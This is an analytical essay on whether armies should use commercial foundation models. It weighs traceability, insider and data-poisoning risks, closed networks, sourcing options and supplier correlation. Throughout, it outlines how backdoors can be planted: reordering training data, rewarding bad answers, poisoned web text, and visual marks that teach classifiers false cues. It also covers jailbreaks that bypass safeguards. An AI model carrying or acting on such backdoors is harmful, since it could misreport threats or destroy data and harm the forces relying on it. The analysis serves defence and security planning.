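Better contracts would give an army time to change suppliers, but it would still have to trust whichever developer it chose. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) suggest the more drastic remedy of keeping military AI separate from commercial foundation models. Khlaaf and Myers West were at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, and Whittaker was at Signal, which runs a private messaging service. Much of the paper is about their fear that models trained on personal data could help an enemy find and target people, but their argument about tampering doesn't depend on this.

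### The traceability argument

Khlaaf and colleagues begin with traceability, a requirement that military and other safety-critical systems already have to meet. They define it as tracking and documenting everything that goes into a product throughout its development and manufacture, to guarantee that nobody has compromised any part of the process. If a missile has a faulty valve, for instance, the buyer can find out who made it and which other missiles contain valves from the same batch.

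They then argue that commercial foundation models can't meet this requirement. Nobody can say who wrote all the web text in the training data, or why. Nor can anyone say who did all the work of preparing data, ranking answers and building the infrastructure, or why they did it as they did. One worker could plant a backdoor just by changing the order of the training examples, and another could deliberately reward bad answers. Debates about human control of weapons usually concern the person who supervises the finished system and ignore these workers.

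They also don't think an army can fix the problem afterwards. They write that researchers can always construct attacks that work on all existing foundation models, so an enemy could bypass whatever fine-tuning or safeguards the army adds. They conclude that commercial models may be impossible to make secure enough for military deployment, and that armed forces may need separate models.

Their recommendations are more cautious. They want a traceability mandate for all military AI, but only ask governments to assess whether they can develop military models without commercial sources, and whether such models would be more accurate and protect secrets better. They also concede that separate models would still make the errors typical of neural networks, and that an enemy who could observe a model's answers might still extract its training data.

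### How well the argument has held up

Later experiments support what Khlaaf and colleagues say about data and labour. Souly, Hu and their colleagues planted backdoors through pretraining text, and Draganov and colleagues passed on a hidden preference through harmless-looking fine-tuning data.

The same experiments weaken the claim that traceability would guarantee security. Anyone can trace the data behind Olmo and Apertus, yet people unknown to the developers wrote most of it. Records help to trace a backdoor once somebody has noticed it, but preventing one also requires limiting who can contribute data. The risk therefore depends more on who can contribute data than on whether a model is commercial or military. A company that trains a model on a navy's audited sensor images may run less risk than a defence ministry that trains its own model on a web crawl.

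The claim about universal attacks treats jailbreaks and backdoors as the same problem. A jailbreak may well work on many models, but a backdoor exists only in models that learned it from poisoned data or inherited it from another model. To use a jailbreak, an enemy also has to get text into the model's input, which is harder on a closed network, although a captured document or an intercepted message might contain that text.

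Khlaaf and colleagues also point out that the public can use the commercial models that underlie military versions, so an enemy can practise attacks on them. It could test which inputs fool the public version, or plant backdoors in an open-weight copy to learn which ones survive fine-tuning. A secret military model would make such practice much less reliable.

The military has moved in the opposite direction. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who did not recommend commercial models for operational use. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by May 2026 the Pentagon was integrating large language models into Maven, a system that helps staff choose battlefield targets.

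### What a closed network fixes

A closed network protects well against a supplier altering its model during operations, which the US government warned Anthropic might do. Every new file has to enter at a point the army controls, where staff can check its hash and signature. The developer can't force an update on the army, because somebody inside has to install it.

Claude Gov, Anthropic's version of Claude for national security users, shows how complete this separation can be. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the model runs with a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't change what the model does. Anthropic's ban on certain uses existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing it.

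A closed network also blocks any backdoor that has to reach an outside server, but a backdoor already in the model's weights could still delete local files or understate an enemy's strength.

Isolation also has drawbacks. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that US national security agencies were short of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. The agencies could do some work on unclassified networks, which use commercial data centres, but former intelligence officials warned that this might expose secrets. If the closed network is too slow, staff have a reason to avoid it.

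### Four ways to get a military model

An army can put a commercial model on a classified network, adapt an open-weight model itself, train a foundation model only on data it controls, or build small models for single tasks.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, makes the best case for open-weight models in its brief *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*. An army can run such a model on its own machines without certifying the developer, and any contractor with the right skills can retune it. CSIS compares this with access to an aircraft's technical data. In a helicopter programme worth nearly $70 billion, the US Army turned down a bid $3.6 billion below the winning one because it didn't fully meet the army's requirements for such access.

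CSIS also suggests that public access to the weights makes it easier to find vulnerabilities. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made the same argument, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Nvidia's own agreement with the Pentagon centres on its open Nemotron models. Open weights let thousands of people test a model and run detectors on it, but outsiders are unlikely to stumble on a trigger that names a classified system.

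Models adapted in-house are also still built on general-purpose models. The IBM Defense Model, for example, combines IBM's general-purpose Granite models with military doctrine and data from Janes, a defence intelligence company. IT-Online's *IBM launches new defence-focused AI model* (2025) reports that the model can run without an outside connection. Janes can vouch for its own data but not for the text IBM used to pretrain Granite.

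An army that trains a foundation model only on controlled data avoids inheriting these vulnerabilities. Outsiders would find it very hard to add anything to the data, but the army would have far less text to train on. Even the openly licensed collection by Kandpal and colleagues was less than a tenth the size of Olmo's training data.

Small models are the easiest to protect, because one person may be able to check all the training data and voting defences work best on simple tasks. Khlaaf and colleagues add that narrow models can also be better at their job. But many developers start from a general image network trained by somebody else, and Gu and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive partial retraining. An enemy could also influence the training data without access to it, because it has some control over what an army's cameras see. If it painted a mark on its fuel lorries for years,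 a classifier might learn that the mark means a harmless vehicle. The enemy could then paint the same mark on missile launchers to disguise them.

Nobody seems to have tested the four options against one another, so the ratings below are judgements based on the evidence in this and earlier sections.

| Option | Exposure to poisoned data | Insider risk | Cost to the army | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
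| Commercial model on a classified network | High, from web text and bought data | Developer's staff, whom the army can't supervise | Moderate: licences and secure data centres | Highest, but new versions arrive late |
| Open-weight model adapted in-house | High in pretraining, low in the army's own data | Original developer's staff and the army's own team | Moderate: hardware and fine-tuning | Usually somewhat lower, but easier to adapt |
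| Foundation model trained only on controlled data | Low | A small team with wide powers | Very high | Much lower |
| Small model for one task | Lowest, if trained from scratch on audited data | Labellers and contractors | Low for each model, but the army needs many | Good at its task and useless for others |

### The case against separation

The main objection is that an army with weaker AI might lose battles in which a stronger but compromised model would have done no harm. US officials already complain that their AI tools lag behind commercial ones. One told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed missing features, such as the inability to build agents on the Pentagon's platform, rather than the models themselves. An army that trained its own foundation model would probably also have to accept a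 weaker model.

Armed forces also can't match commercial spending. According to George Washington University, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, counted four companies investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres, chips and research. Even if an army could pay for one training run, it would have to train new models repeatedly to keep up. Michael told Vincent that the leading model changes every month, or perhaps every week.

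A secret model would also have fewer testers. Suppose a fault appears once in a million uses. In a public chatbot with 100 million uses a day, it would appear about 100 times a day, and somebody would soon report it. In a military model with 10,000 uses a day, it would appear about once every 100 days. Public use exposes accidental faults much better than it exposes deliberate backdoors, but accidental faults can also kill people, and an enemy can exploit them.

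Building military models separately would also change the insider risk. An army can vet a small team more thoroughly than a company vets thousands of employees, but in a small team the same few people may choose the data, run the training and approve the release. A foreign intelligence service that recruited one of them might gain more control over the model than it could by recruiting one engineer at a large company. Secrecy would also keep out the academic researchers who find many of the attacks and defences.

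Training on secret data creates another problem, which supports the concession by Khlaaf and colleagues. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* describes experts' concern that a model trained on classified reports could reveal soldiers' names or other secrets to staff who aren't cleared to see them. External leaks are less likely because the Pentagon's systems for this work have no internet connection. An army could train a separate model for each clearance level, but that would multiply the cost.

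These objections are weaker against small models than against a general military model. A target classifier doesn't have to match the latest chatbot, and an army can afford to replace it.

### Would several suppliers fail together?

An army that can't build its own foundation model can buy models from several companies. Michael told Vincent that, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic, relying on one model had been a mistake because a sole supplier might fall behind its competitors. Using several suppliers may also protect against backdoors, depending on how the army uses the models and whether they tend to be compromised together.

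Suppose that each of two models has a probability p of containing a certain backdoor, and that the correlation between the two events is ρ. The probability that both contain it is

P(both) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If p is 10% and the models are independent (ρ = 0), the probability that both have the backdoor, P(both), is 1%. If ρ is 0.8, it is 8.2%, so the second model adds hardly any protection. The probability that at least one model has the backdoor is 2p − P(both), or 19% with independent models and 11.8% with ρ = 0.8. An army that lets staff choose between two models is therefore more likely to have a compromised one than an army with a single model. It benefits from independence only if it makes the models check each other, for example by requiring both to agree before an agent runs a risky command. Michael instead described users' preferences, saying that Maven users liked the newer versions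 of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both, so each has its advantages depending on the mission.

Nobody has measured ρ for backdoors, but there is some evidence about ordinary mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. A model's error on each question was the probability it gave to "yes" minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. The study suggests overlapping web data, similar post-training and similar network designs as possible reasons.

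Those figures probably overstate how much the models share the same faults. If two perfect forecasters both give an event its true probability of 10%, and it happens, both have an error of −0.9. Over many questions, their errors would have a correlation of 1, although neither had made a mistake. Jo (2026) makes a more general version of this point in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Models often fail together because some questions are hard, so researchers have to decide how much agreement to expect from independent models. Jo found that their conclusions can change drastically depending on this decision and on which models and questions they choose.

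Still, models may not become more independent of one another as they improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found in three datasets that more accurate models make similar mistakes. This also affects the use of one model to judge another. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) found that ordinary training often doesn't produce varied models unless the developer aims for variety.

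For backdoors, the correlation should depend on who planted them. Poisoned web pages can reach every developer that uses Common Crawl, though different filters will let different pages through. An insider at one company normally can't tamper with another company's model, so insider backdoors in two suppliers' models should be close to independent, unless one company trains on answers from the other's model, as the Olmo team did with Gemini's. An army that wants a more independent check could pair a language model with a small model trained on the army's own sensor data, instead of with a second chatbot.

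### National and military programmes

Several governments have announced plans for their own military AI since 2025, and most of them start from a general model. In March 2026 news outlets reported that the Pentagon was building alternatives to Claude. But in Mint's *Anthropic shut out of US defence deals?*, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said only that it was bringing several language models into "government-owned environments", which means running other companies' models on government systems. The department's plan to have companies train copies of their models on classified data goes further, though The Decoder reports that it will start with a trial on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

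India has gone further towards a national supplier. In October 2026 its armed forces signed a five-year agreement with Sarvam, a company in Bengaluru. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* lists target acquisition and decision support among the uses, and a model called Sarvam 105B among the tools. Das reports in *Sarvam To Set Up AI Framework For Forces* that a separate, firewalled division will do the work. The services will use the same foundation models, which makes it easier to share improvements but also means one backdoor could affect all three services. Sarvam is one of 12 organisations that share in a national AI programme with a five-year budget of 103.72 billion rupees, a little over $1 billion.

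ZDNet Korea's *국방 안보, 'K-AI'로 무장…민·관·군 AI 대전환 본격화* reported in February 2026 that South Korea's government would give public defence data to the teams building the country's foundation models, and that it hopes to develop specialised military models from them later.

Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, doubts that such programmes bring real independence. South Korea's project runs on Nvidia chips, and India's has so far deployed more than 38,000 processors, all foreign. Gupta worries that a foreign government could have a supplier cut off a military customer, or quietly make its service slower or less accurate. That risk is greatest when the model runs in the supplier's cloud. A country that holds the weights and owns the chips can keep using both, even if it can't buy more chips. Buying from several American companies would protect a foreign army less, because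 they all answer to the same government.

Gupta also wants companies to keep civilian and military work on separate infrastructure, partly because Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026. Separation would protect civilian services from becoming targets, but it would not change how anyone trains the models.

None of these governments appears to have announced a large model trained only on vetted data. A domestic developer is easier to inspect and hold to account under national law, but its crawler can collect the same poisoned pages as an American one. Swissinfo's *Swiss defence firm RUAG to rely entirely on Swiss AI* reports that RUAG's internal assistant will use a light model from the Lausanne company Giotto.AI. The model can run offline and reportedly uses much less data than its American and Chinese competitors. If that includes training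 data, people could check a much larger share of it by hand.
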